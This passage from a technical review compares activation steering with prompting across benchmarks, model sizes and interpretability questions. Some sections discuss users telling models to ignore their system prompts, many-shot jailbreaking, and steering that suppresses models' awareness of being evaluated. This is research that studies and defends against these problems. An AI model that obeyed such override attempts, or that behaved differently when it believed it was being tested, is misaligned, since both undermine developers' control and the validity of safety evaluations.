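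Here $c$ is the description, $v$ is the network's output and $T$ sets the overall strength. If $v$ were always the same vector, this would be ordinary steering at strength $T$. The network has 98 million parameters for Gemma 2 2B and 255 million for Gemma 2 9B, and the researchers trained it on about 16,000 concepts. HyperSteer, an earlier method in their comparison, also uses a second network but produces one vector in a single step. The table gives scores at layer 20, or on the same concepts for methods that steer several layers.

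| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| One vector, RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| One vector, imitating a prompt | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Fixed vectors at every layer, imitating a prompt | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

FLAS can also steer towards concepts that were not in its training data, as a prompt can. For these concepts, it scored 1.015 on the smaller model, compared with 0.762 for prompting. On the larger model, it scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091. This lead of 0.022 may well be chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval for FLAS's score on the smaller model extends almost 0.05 either way.

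Fine-tuning has improved too. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026) reported 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma 2 2B, compared with Wu's 0.641, and 0.867 for an adapter that only shifts activations. The relabelled SAE components matched the original LoRA baseline, but that baseline is well below these newer results. Scores also vary widely between concepts, which averages hide. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains vectors that act only on prompt tokens and reports scores of up to 0.982, with a standard deviation of 0.324 across concepts.

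The largest published scores come from Jafari and colleagues, but they aren't on the same scale as the others. Their method, MetaSteer, trains small additions to the weights of the attention layers, which makes it closer to LoRA than to a steering vector. Across six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with up to 9 billion parameters, it scored between 1.51 and 1.62, while prompting scored between 0.97 and 1.53. These figures match the result of averaging the ratings first and then taking the harmonic mean, which gave 1.46 instead of 0.94 in the invented example. That probably helps explain why prompting on Gemma 2 2B scored 1.05 in their run and 0.731 in Wu's. With both methods scored this way, MetaSteer still beat prompting on all six models, though by only 0.06 on Qwen3 4B.

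FLAS leads on the two Gemma 2 models, and MetaSteer scores higher than prompting on small Llama and Qwen models, by the MetaSteer paper's own calculation. On Gemma 3 12B and 27B, prompting has the best published score, but that comparison predates A-PSR and FLAS. None of these results comes from a frontier model.

The ranking also changes when side effects count, since no steering method tested by Yang and colleagues beat the better prompt on both effect and damage. To check that this didn't depend on weighting all eleven side effects equally, they drew a million random sets of weights. The prompt kept its position in more than 99.8 percent of the draws on both models. When most of the weight fell on a few side effects, the prompt kept its position in 89 percent of draws on the smaller model and 92 percent on the larger.

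In the same tests, FLAS was the least robust of 13 methods when the requests weren't in English. Prompting kept all of its gain in the combined score, A-PSR kept 92 percent, difference in means kept 46 percent, and FLAS kept 43 percent. A developer who chose FLAS for its AxBench score would have picked one of the worst options for a multilingual product.

### When a vector may still be preferable

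A user's message can counteract a developer's prompt because both are text in the same conversation. A steering vector acts outside that text. This difference matters when a developer wants to keep a concept out of the answers. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this by having users request the concept that the developer wanted to suppress. They scored the answers as in AxBench but reversed the concept rating, so that an answer received a rating of 2 for leaving the concept out.

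Prompts outperformed RePS vectors on ordinary requests, scoring 1.297 to 1.035 on Gemma 3 12B and 1.258 to 1.031 on Gemma 3 27B. The researchers then tested 20 strict rules, similar to those in system prompts, with user messages that told the model to ignore its system prompt. Here the vectors did better, scoring 0.870 to 0.427 on the 12B model and 0.734 to 0.275 on the 27B model. Repeating the system prompt after the user's message made prompting even less effective. Larger models were easier to persuade to ignore their system prompts, apparently because they are better at following instructions, including the user's.

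On each of the two Gemma 2 models, the vector beat the prompt at one of the two layers tested and lost at the other. Users can also attack with many-shot jailbreaking, where they fill the prompt with examples of the model breaking the rule. Against this attack on Gemma 3 12B, the vector did much better than a system prompt in the usual position but only about as well as one placed after the user's message. However, the model tended to reveal the system prompt when it was placed there.

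Vectors may also suit developers who have little data. On Gemma 2 9B, Yang and colleagues found that difference in means kept a relatively large share of its effect with only a few training examples, while A-PSR, FLAS and LoRA needed more. But difference in means had a small effect to begin with. In safety assessments, researchers have a different reason to use vectors, because a prompt telling a model that it isn't being tested may make the model more likely to treat the situation as a test.

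Developers can often use steering and prompting together. Heyman and Vandeputte combined the prompt with their single-layer method on the formatting instructions that were difficult for steering alone. The share of instructions followed rose on all four models, from 72.5 to 89.8 percent on Phi-3-mini, from 66.8 to 83.2 on Gemma 2 2B, from 61.8 to 85.5 on Mistral 7B, and from 85.7 to 93.1 on Gemma 2 9B. Coherence, scored out of 100, barely changed on Gemma 2 9B and fell two to six points on the others.

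## Results that changed with the model

Most of the tests described so far compare methods on a single model. A Google DeepMind project ended up testing a trained steering vector on two versions of Gemini 1.5. On the first version, the vector beat prompting by about 12 percentage points on TruthfulQA. On the second, prompting caught up, and the team ended the project. Results on open models vary just as much, and researchers disagree about whether steering becomes less effective as models get larger.

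### A trained vector for Gemini

The DeepMind team, which included Alex Turner, wanted Gemini's answers to reflect more of what the model knew. They hypothesized that steering would improve performance more than fine-tuning or example answers in the prompt, as some of the 2023 papers had suggested for small models. They also hypothesized that it would need less data and fewer trained parameters than LoRA, and that it would let developers respond faster to newly discovered problems, such as a new way around the model's safety training, because a vector takes little time to train and test.

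CAA had done well on Gemini 1.0, but early results suggested that this didn't carry over to 1.5, so the team trained a vector by gradient descent instead. They used a method they call BiDPO, which Cao and colleagues had introduced in 2024 as BiPO ("bi-directional preference optimization"). It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to fine-tune a model on pairs of better and worse answers, so that training changes only one vector.

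For a question $x$ with a correct answer $y^+$ and an incorrect answer $y^-$, training either adds the vector $v$ ($d = 1$) or subtracts it ($d = -1$), and computes

$$\Delta_d = \log\frac{P(y^+ \mid x;\ h + dv)}{P(y^+ \mid x;\ h)} - \log\frac{P(y^- \mid x;\ h + dv)}{P(y^- \mid x;\ h)}$$

Each fraction compares an answer's probability with and without the vector. Training then adjusts $v$ to reduce the loss

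$$-\log\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d\beta\Delta_d}}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. Suppose that adding the vector raises the log-probability of the correct answer by 2 and lowers that of the incorrect answer by 1. Then $\Delta_d$ is 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is 0.55, compared with 0.69 for a vector that has no effect. If subtracting the vector does exactly the opposite, $\Delta_d$ is −3 and $d$ is −1, so the loss is again 0.55. The vector therefore has to work in both directions. The team later found that ordinary DPO produced equally good vectors and recommended it as the simpler choice.

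Training used 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, and validation used another 256. The table gives the gain over the unsteered model, which scored about 75 percent in both versions.

| Method | Gain on 1.5v1 Flash (points) | Gain on 1.5v2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 examples in the prompt | 4 | 20 |
| BiDPO vector | 16 | 17.6 |
| LoRA | 17.8 | at least 20 |
| LoRA and vector | 19 | no more than LoRA alone |

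On the first version, the vector did almost as well as LoRA despite changing only one layer, while LoRA changed them all. Combining them gave the highest score, 93.3 percent, but the lead over LoRA alone was smaller than its standard error of 1.7 points.

A single training step on a single question raised the TruthfulQA score by 10.5 points and lowered the MMLU score by only one point. Some vectors raised the TruthfulQA score by about 11 points without lowering the model's scores on a range of general multiple-choice tests. When Gemini 1.5 Pro compared free-form answers from the steered and unsteered Flash models, it chose the steered ones 56.6 percent of the time. An internal client that tried both steering and system prompts strongly preferred steering. But when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the vectors lowered its MMLU score, and the team concluded that a product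 would need steering that switches on only for some inputs.

### What the update changed

Nearly all of these advantages disappeared with Version 2, even though the upgrade was moderate. On TruthfulQA, the vector clearly lost its 12-point lead, bringing the score to 92.6 percent while 256 examples in the prompt brought it to 95. The vector may not have been worse than prompting, because with 256 test questions, a gap of 2.4 points is only slightly larger than its standard error.

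The vector still helped at least as much as before, but the new models were better at following instructions and learning from examples, so the same examples that had added 4 points now added 20. In hindsight, the team thought that version 1 had been unusually poor at learning from its prompt, and that the vector had compensated for this weakness, which the next version no longer had.

Steering itself did worse in other tests. On version 2, the vectors slightly lowered the quality of free-form answers. The researchers confirmed this by rating pairs of answers without knowing which was which. Training a vector on a single question no longer gave a statistically significant gain, while LoRA gained 13 points from 16 questions. The internal client, given a new vector for the new model, now strongly preferred the system prompt.

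One apparent success came from a scoring error rather than from the model. On version 1, vectors trained on TruthfulQA seemed to raise the score on one part of HaluEval, a test of whether a model recognises made-up answers, from 25 to 56 percent. The team then discovered that they had reversed the correct answer for every question. If each question has only two possible answers, the true score had fallen from 75 to 44 percent. The researchers also came to doubt the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, because a vector might score well by picking up simple patterns in its answers. Fine-tuning and example prompts could exploit the same patterns, so this problem casts more doubt on whether the vector made Gemini truthful than on how the methods ranked.

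In their post-mortem, the researchers wrote that they would have saved time by reading a sample of every dataset by hand, testing long answers sooner, and automatically checking the underlying software, where faults had compromised some results. They also wanted larger test sets, because on theirs a gain had to be about 10 points to be statistically meaningful. They had not kept complete results for example prompts on version 1, which limited the detail of the comparison between versions.

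Turner had once expected activation vectors to become best practice. He now wrote that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, who had been sceptical, had predicted the outcome better than he had. Turner still thought steering was useful for specific purposes and for learning something about how language models work, but he no longer expected it to improve benchmark scores generally without trade-offs. The team remained most hopeful about vectors trained with DPO and applied only under certain conditions, particularly to correct specific faults.

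Wu and colleagues, in their follow-up to AxBench, cite the Gemini project as evidence that BiPO is less effective on models of the size that companies deploy. The TruthfulQA scores don't support this, since the vector raised them slightly more on the second version than on the first. In the group's own tests on the two Gemma 2 models, however, BiPO vectors scored only 0.17 to 0.22 on AxBench, far below vectors trained with RePS. Wu's group suspects that BiPO keeps the steered model too close to the unsteered one to produce unusual text, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. A method can therefore work well for shifting a model's choice between given answers but poorly for changing what it writes.

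### Three related methods on 36 models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) made a much wider comparison in *Steering off Course*, testing three methods on up to 36 open models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The papers that introduced the methods had each used only a few models. None of the methods is CAA, so the results show how well related techniques, rather than steering vectors in the usual sense, transfer between models.

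The first method, DoLa, doesn't change the activations at all. It relies on the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final step early and converts the residual stream after any layer into probabilities for the next token. DoLa finds the earlier layer whose probabilities $q_P$ differ most from the final ones $q_L$, and scores each reasonably likely token by how much its probability has grown:

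$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \log\frac{q_L(x)}{q_P(x)}$$

In an invented example, a model is completing a sentence about Australia's capital. After an early layer, "Sydney" has a probability of 0.30 and "Canberra" 0.10. After the last layer, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.35. The model would normally choose "Sydney", but DoLa chooses "Canberra" because its probability grew by a factor of 3.5, compared with only 1.3 for "Sydney". This works only if correct answers gain more than wrong ones in the later layers.

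The original DoLa paper reported results only for the first generation of Llama. On the 7-billion-parameter version, Da Silva and colleagues reproduced a gain in accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, from 26 to 32 percent. On another of the test's measures, the gain was about half the published one, because the original calculation had added up raw scores without converting them into probabilities, which can favour answers of a certain length. Of nine other models, only Pythia 6.9B improved in accuracy, from 23 to 26 percent. Five didn't change and three got worse, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 44 to 39 percent. These results use the best settings for each model. In the four models the researchers examined layer by layer, correct and incorrect answers both stayed improbable until the same layer and then became more probable together, so the early layers offered little to contrast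 with.

The other two methods try to replace the examples in a prompt. A prompt might list "hot, cold" and "tall, short" so that the model gives the opposite of the next word. To build a function vector, researchers average the outputs of selected attention heads over many such prompts and add the averages together. A task vector is simply the activation at one layer after the model has read a prompt with examples. Both then change the activation $h$ for a prompt without examples:

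$$h \mapsto a\,h + \lambda v$$

For function vectors, $a$ is 1, so the vector is added as in ordinary steering, while for task vectors $a$ is 0, so the vector replaces the activation. Unlike CAA, neither method subtracts the activations for texts without a behaviour. Both are meant to make the model perform a task, such as translating a word, rather than to change its manner or preferences.

The researchers used 11 tasks involving antonyms, verb tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared each vector's accuracy with the same model's accuracy given five examples in its prompt. The table gives the share of model-task combinations in which the vector recovered more than a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

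| Method | Over 50% recovered | Over 75% | Over 90% | Over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, original settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The figures in the middle row are generous because they take the best result over every layer, eight attention-head counts and eight strengths, but function vectors still fell well short of a five-example prompt in almost half of the combinations. The difference between the first two rows also shows that copying settings from one model to another can make a method look much worse than it is. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), a newer comparison of small models, found the same problem with steering vectors taken from probes. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B needed strengths more than 20 times larger than those that worked on Llama 3.2 3B.

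Tuning doesn't remove all the differences. Function vectors for translating from English worked poorly in many models. The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant improved the results of function vectors on average but worsened those of task vectors. The theory behind function vectors is that a few attention heads carry the task. But for naming capital cities in a Mistral 7B model, the vector needed 128 heads to have any effect and kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads.

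Da Silva and colleagues found no explanation in the number of layers and heads, the vocabulary size or the other model features they checked. They also examined OLMo, whose developers publish copies from different points in training, to see whether a late training stage had made DoLa ineffective. But the pattern that makes DoLa ineffective was already present very early in training. The cause remains unknown, since the models also differ in their training data and in many other ways.

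They also criticise the field for sharing much of the interpretability research behind steering in blog posts, with exciting findings and little formal evaluation. The logit lens did begin as a blog post, but DoLa, function vectors and task vectors all appeared at peer-reviewed conferences, and peer review did not ensure that anyone tested them on a wide range of models.

Steering can also work in two models but be specific to the intended vector in only one. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares function vectors with other directions of the same length. In a Llama model, the vector for the intended task had a normalised effect of 0.82, while none of four comparison directions exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.54, but three of the comparison directions had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. A random direction reached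 0.18, so the Qwen model did not respond equally to every direction. A researcher who tested only the intended vector would have counted both models as successes.

### The Llama 2 curve

The best-known evidence that steering weakens with size comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They used CAA to steer the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 towards and away from refusing dangerous requests, in a multiple-choice test. They tried each layer in turn and fitted a curve to the largest effect in each model:

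$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

Here $x$ is the number of parameters in billions and $y$ is the peak change in how often the model gives the refusing answer.

| Parameters (billions) | $2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.127 | 0.208 |
| 13 | 0.010 | 0.091 |
| 70 | less than 0.000001 | 0.081 |

On the curve, the effect falls by more than half between the first two models and then hardly changes, although the third model is more than five times the size of the second. Even if the curve is right, it implies that the effect of steering will level off at about 0.08 rather than eventually disappear.

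The curve has three adjustable numbers, and the researchers fitted it to three models. It can pass exactly through almost any three points that fall and then flatten out, so the good fit is no evidence that the relationship is exponential. The curve also fails outside the range of those models, giving a change in probability of 1.66 for a model with 1 billion parameters when the maximum possible change is 1.

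The three models may also have differed in how much room they had to change. In the original CAA tests, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78 without steering, so no vector could have raised it by more than 0.22. In all three models, Ali and colleagues got larger effects when they steered away from refusal than toward it. They think this is because safety training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal. They suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it, but they didn't test this. They suggest trying stronger vectors or steering several layers at once in the larger models, either of which might restore the effect.

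### False facts in Gemma 3

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, predicts a more serious decline. It argues that steering is useful only when it is strong enough to affect the model's output but not so strong that the model becomes incoherent. If that range narrows as models improve, eventually no strength will work.

To test this, the author had Claude try to steer Google's Gemma 3 models into giving a wrong answer to the question "What type of bird is a caracara?" (it is a falcon). The vector was the activation at the last word of a sentence calling the caracara an owl, minus the activation at the last word of the same sentence with "hawk" instead. At each steering strength, Claude measured how many answers contained "owl" and how well the model did on five simple Python exercises. The usable range of strengths shrank as model size increased, and the larger models became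 incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two more questions, about Canberra and the planet Mercury, showed the same trend in the three smaller models.

The experiment used false facts to imitate one use of steering in safety tests, suppressing evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). But a large model may resist a false fact simply because it gives the true one a higher probability before steering. Suppose that a vector raises the logit of "owl" relative to "falcon" by 2 per unit of strength in two models. If "owl" starts 4 behind in the small model and 12 behind in the large one, the small model's answer changes once the strength passes 2, and the large model's only once it passes 6, when its text may already be incoherent. The two models have the same steerability, but the experiment can't distinguish this case from one where the vector has less effect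 on the larger model.

In the comments, the author favoured a similar explanation, that larger models probably recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, so a single intervention is less likely to override them. The author also thought that a well-known fact might be harder to change than a vague impression that a conversation is a test. If so, the results provide little evidence about most of the behaviours that researchers steer.

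Other commenters objected to the method. One said it was the simplest form of steering, and that better vectors might keep working as models become more complex. The author replied that safety would then depend on someone continually finding better vectors. Another recommended steering more layers and using more varied questions. This commenter also reported that a method based on the model's weights had shown no clear limit in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. A third suggested that Google might have made its public models resistant to steering, which the author thought unlikely because Google releases Gemma for research.

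There is also direct evidence that larger Gemma 3 models respond to steering. Wu and colleagues' RePS vectors, each added at a single layer, worked on both the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions. *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3* describes using SAE components to change the 27-billion version's behaviour, including its awareness of being evaluated. The owl experiment was meant to imitate this use of steering. It therefore shows that one simple kind of vector fails to implant false facts in these models, but it doesn't show that the models can't be steered.

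### Models that correct themselves

A stranger kind of resistance also comes up in the forum post. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied it in five models in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked each model to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering it with an SAE component for an unrelated topic. They tuned the steering strength for each component so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

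When steered, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped partway through an answer, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. In one answer, it began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then corrected itself and gave a much better explanation, though with a stray reference to a law of optics. It restarted in 7.4 percent of 4,877 answers and improved on its first attempt in about half of those, or 3.8 percent of the total. The rate was below 1 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and in three Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers.

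Reading off-topic text can be enough to make a model restart its answer, so a restart doesn't require the model to detect the vector. An unsteered copy of Llama, given the off-topic beginning of an answer, restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, more often than the steered model did in a matched comparison (2 to 3 percent). Having relevant text to build on accounts for about half of the improvement after a restart, and the cause of the rest is unclear. Under continued steering, answers scored 8.7 for relevance with no prior text, 30.4 when they continued a relevant passage written without steering, and 54.5 when they continued the model's own correction.

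A recovery rate of 3.8 percent leaves steering largely intact, although the researchers counted only explicit restarts and may have missed other recoveries. McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training, so the result doesn't establish a trend with size. They also steered the 70-billion-parameter model 41 percent of the way through its layers and the others between 48 and 62 percent, so a larger share of its layers could respond to the steering. They see their result as consistent with the Llama 2 curve, but restarts can't have caused that curve, because it was based on one-letter answers, which are too short to contain a restart.

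Prompting may matter more in practice. When the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to get back on topic if it noticed itself drifting, the recovery rate rose to 14.8 percent. A developer's instruction to stay focused could therefore weaken a steering vector the same developer relies on. The researchers have not yet tested steering towards safety-relevant behaviours such as honesty, where the model might not treat the steered text as a mistake.

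### Larger models that respond better

Several comparisons found that steering has more effect on larger models. Billa tested Pythia, a family of open models built for comparisons between sizes. From 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average gain in the target's probability grew by a factor of about 3.4, and the number of concepts that his diagnostic classed as steerable rose from 5 to 9 out of 23. Both figures levelled off after 2.8 billion parameters. These results rule out a steady decline in steering's effect from the smallest models upwards, but they don't contradict the Llama 2 results, which start at 7 billion parameters.

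The trend also depends on the method. Wu and colleagues' RePS vectors did slightly better on the larger of the two Gemma 3 models, but the score for LoReFT with the same training fell from 0.65 on the 12-billion-parameter model to 0.44 on the 27-billion-parameter one. Wu and colleagues think a more thorough search for settings might have helped, so the drop could be due to poor tuning rather than the method.

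The broadest evidence in favour of large models comes from a line of work that Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, began. At every layer, they train a nonlinear predictor $f$ to recognise a concept from the activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of labelled prompts. They then compute

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$$

where $\nabla f(x_i)$ is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest at $x_i$. The leading eigenvector of $M$ is the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive overall, and they use it as the steering vector for that layer. They add these vectors at every layer and every token, so no single layer has to carry the whole effect. The method steered Llama 3.1 8B towards some concepts for which earlier contrastive methods had failed.

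The same researchers published a larger study in *Science* in February 2026. It covered 512 concepts, including fears, moods and places, in some of the largest open models, among them Llama and DeepSeek. They reported that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", the opposite of the conclusion from Llama 2. This is much broader evidence than a test of refusal alone or three questions about facts. Steering every layer may also explain part of the difference, since a large model has more layers that can counteract a change made at only one. But a model that is easier to steer isn't necessarily better steered than prompted. On Gemini, the vector improved TruthfulQA results as much as before but lost its lead because the newer model made better use of its prompt.

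Closed models are harder to assess. Beaglehole's group couldn't test commercial models such as Claude, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026). Anthropic steers its own frontier models in safety assessments, so some vectors evidently still affect models of that size. But outside researchers can't measure how the effect has changed from one generation to the next.

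## Whether a vector stands for the concept it is named after

Researchers name a steering vector after the behaviour in its contrastive pairs, so a vector made from sycophantic and unsycophantic answers is called "the sycophancy vector". Studies since 2025 give little support for what such names imply, that the model represents the named behaviour along that direction. Vectors pointing in very different directions can have similar effects, and some vectors for risk-taking worked largely by making models choose bigger numbers.

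### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a language model represents a concept as a direction in its activations, and the intensity of the concept as a distance along that direction. If $\hat f$ is the direction, with length 1, any activation $z$ splits into two parts:

$$z = z_\perp + \alpha \hat f, \qquad \alpha = z \cdot \hat f$$

$\alpha$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and $z_\perp$ holds everything else. Adding $\lambda \hat f$ raises $\alpha$ by $\lambda$ and leaves $z_\perp$ unchanged, which is what steering should do.

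The idea is older than today's language models. In the word vectors of the early 2010s, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Braun distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong form, that all or nearly all of them are. Steering needs only the weak form, but each direction it uses has to meet three conditions. The direction has to stay the same from one prompt to another, or the vector will fail in new settings. Moving further along it has to produce more of the behaviour. It also has to be perpendicular to the directions of other concepts, or steering will change those too, as when steering towards positive sentiment made a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

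Much of the support for the weak form comes from the success of steering itself and from linear probes, which detect sentiment, truthfulness and many other properties. Known exceptions include small recurrent networks that learned to represent different things by different distances along one direction, and language models that arrange the days of the week in a ring. Braun concludes that the strong form is almost certainly false for models like Llama. The forum post *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* had already pointed out in 2024 that much steering research takes the hypothesis for granted.

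### When contrastive pairs agree

If only some behaviours have a direction, steering should be more reliable for those. Braun and colleagues tested this on the 36 multiple-choice datasets they had used to steer Llama 2 7B Chat. For each contrastive pair, they took the difference $d_i$ between its two activations and computed its cosine similarity with the steering vector $v$:

$$\cos(d_i, v) = \frac{d_i \cdot v}{\lVert d_i \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

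This is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In the following invented example, two sets of three pairs produce the same steering vector, (2, 1).

| Pair | Set 1 difference | Cosine with (2, 1) | Set 2 difference | Cosine with (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.00 | (6, 0) | 0.89 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 0.99 | (2, 5) | 0.75 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.95 | (−2, −2) | −0.95 |
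| Mean | (2, 1) | 0.98 | (2, 1) | 0.23 |

The vector (2, 1) alone is not enough to tell which set it came from. It describes every pair in set 1 well, but in set 2 the third pair shows the behaviour by moving in almost the opposite direction, so adding the vector on a similar question could easily backfire.

In the real datasets, a higher average cosine went with larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. In the six datasets that were hardest to steer, many of the differences were scattered or even perpendicular to the vector. A second predictor was how far apart the activations with and without the behaviour lie along the steering direction:

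$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the positions along that direction. If the means are 2 apart, $d'$ is 4 when both standard deviations are 0.5. It falls to 1 when both are 2, because the two groups then overlap heavily. Both measures use only the activations the vector was built from, so a developer can compute them before steering.

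These are correlations across datasets for one model and one question format. Low agreement also doesn't prove that the model lacks a direction for the behaviour. If the answer letters dominated the differences, half would point from B to A and half from A to B, so they would disagree even if they shared a smaller difference in meaning.

The comparison of seven prompt types gives a different reason to doubt that a vector stands for the concept it is named after. Vectors built from the same questions with different prompts steered about equally well, yet the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Too little data can't explain the low cosines, because with 200 or more examples, rebuilding a vector from a new sample with the same type of prompt gave a cosine above 0.99. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 are almost perpendicular, so it is hard to see how both could be the model's one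 direction for the behaviour.

### Different vectors, similar effects

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is unavoidable. For a small push, the change in the model's logits is approximately

$$\Delta o \approx \lambda J v$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how each logit responds to each number in the activation. If some other vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v + v_0$ has the same effect as $v$, and so does $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$. In the earlier two-number example, the logit difference was twice the first number minus the second. The vector (2, 1) raises it by 3, but so do (3, 3) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular to each other. Each differs from (2, 1) by a multiple of (1, 2), to which the logit difference doesn't respond. Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell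 which of the three the model "really" uses.

The argument is sound for a single logit difference. But a real model may not have directions that affect none of its logits, because its vocabulary is much larger than the number of entries in an activation. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that the activations of Llama 3.1 8B varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 directions. That measures where activations usually lie, not how the output responds when someone pushes them elsewhere, and they acknowledge that they haven't verified the connection between the two.

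Their experiments cover five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They added random vectors perpendicular to each steering vector and had classifiers score the output. The scores changed by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen. They also compared difference in means with the first principal component. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their scores never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. Two vectors with no effect would also score alike, so reporting each vector's own effect would make this comparison more convincing. In another test, adding a perpendicular vector changed the scores for truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7 standard deviations, which the researchers attribute to noisy classifiers.

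A check on the logits themselves gives less support than the researchers suggest. In Qwen, steering towards formality moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by a further 40.9, almost as far. The researchers emphasise that 40.9 is less than 57.8, the distance between the logits produced by the real vector and those produced by a random one. However, replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of the same length moves the activation about 1.41 times as far as adding the perpendicular one. If the model responded equally to every direction, the logit distance from adding a vector would therefore be about 0.71 times the distance from replacing one. The ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73. Those for Llama were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, so some added directions may have had less effect there.

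Luo and colleagues provide firmer evidence in *SteerCheck*, at least for one vector. They compared their sycophancy-reducing vector for Qwen3-14B with 960 other directions, again matched by their effect on neutral text. The table groups these directions by their cosine similarity to the sycophancy-reducing vector.

| Average cosine with the real vector | Share of its effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
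| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Directions with a cosine of 0.30 to the real vector, an angle of more than 70 degrees, still had almost three quarters of its effect. Direction clearly mattered, since reversing the vector reversed the effect and none of 320 random directions did as well as the real one. But a researcher who had instead found a direction with a cosine of 0.30 would have seen a respectable result and could have given it the same name. The table covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, and it combines three kinds of direction that differ in more than their angle.

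Beating random directions is a fairly easy test, since in thousands of dimensions nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the real vector. Luo and colleagues also tried a seemingly stricter comparison. They randomly reversed the differences for some of the contrastive pairs before averaging, which should remove whatever the pairs have in common. Four of 320 such directions outperformed the real vector, so it failed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

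All four were close to the original, with cosines above 0.8. Reversing pairs often leaves the direction almost unchanged. In set 1 of the invented example, reversing the third difference gives an average of (1.33, 0.33), which has a cosine of 0.98 with (2, 1). The more the pairs agree, the more likely the shuffled direction is to be close to the real vector or its opposite. Agreement between pairs predicts reliable steering, but it also makes this kind of comparison harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines with the results.

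The vector may also be misnamed. In the test where some users were right and others were wrong, its three failures on supplied text fit a vector for "contradict the user" better than one for "avoid sycophancy".

Another approach is to look for the named concept inside the vector. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* used SAEs to break down steering vectors for 950 concepts, built with four methods at five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The component for the named concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4 percent of cases, no better than chance. This result also depends on the SAEs and their labels. Many of the concepts come from AxBench, where better labels and a better choice of components greatly improved steering, so a component may be missing because of flaws in the SAE or its labels rather than in the vector.

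### One vector for four tasks

All these results would be possible even if each concept had a direction and steering vectors only approximated it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis itself. He took two of its principles from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. The first is that the strength of a concept corresponds to the length of its vector, and the second is that adding the vectors of two concepts produces both concepts.

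In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. Each strength produced only its own task. If increasing the vector's strength only intensified its effect, the higher strengths would have produced more of the first task.

In the second, he found a vector for one task and a vector for another whose sum steers the model towards an unrelated third task. This can't happen where the model responds linearly. If $q$ measures the third task and is a linear function of the activation, the effects add up:

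$$\Delta q(v_1 + v_2) = \Delta q(v_1) + \Delta q(v_2)$$

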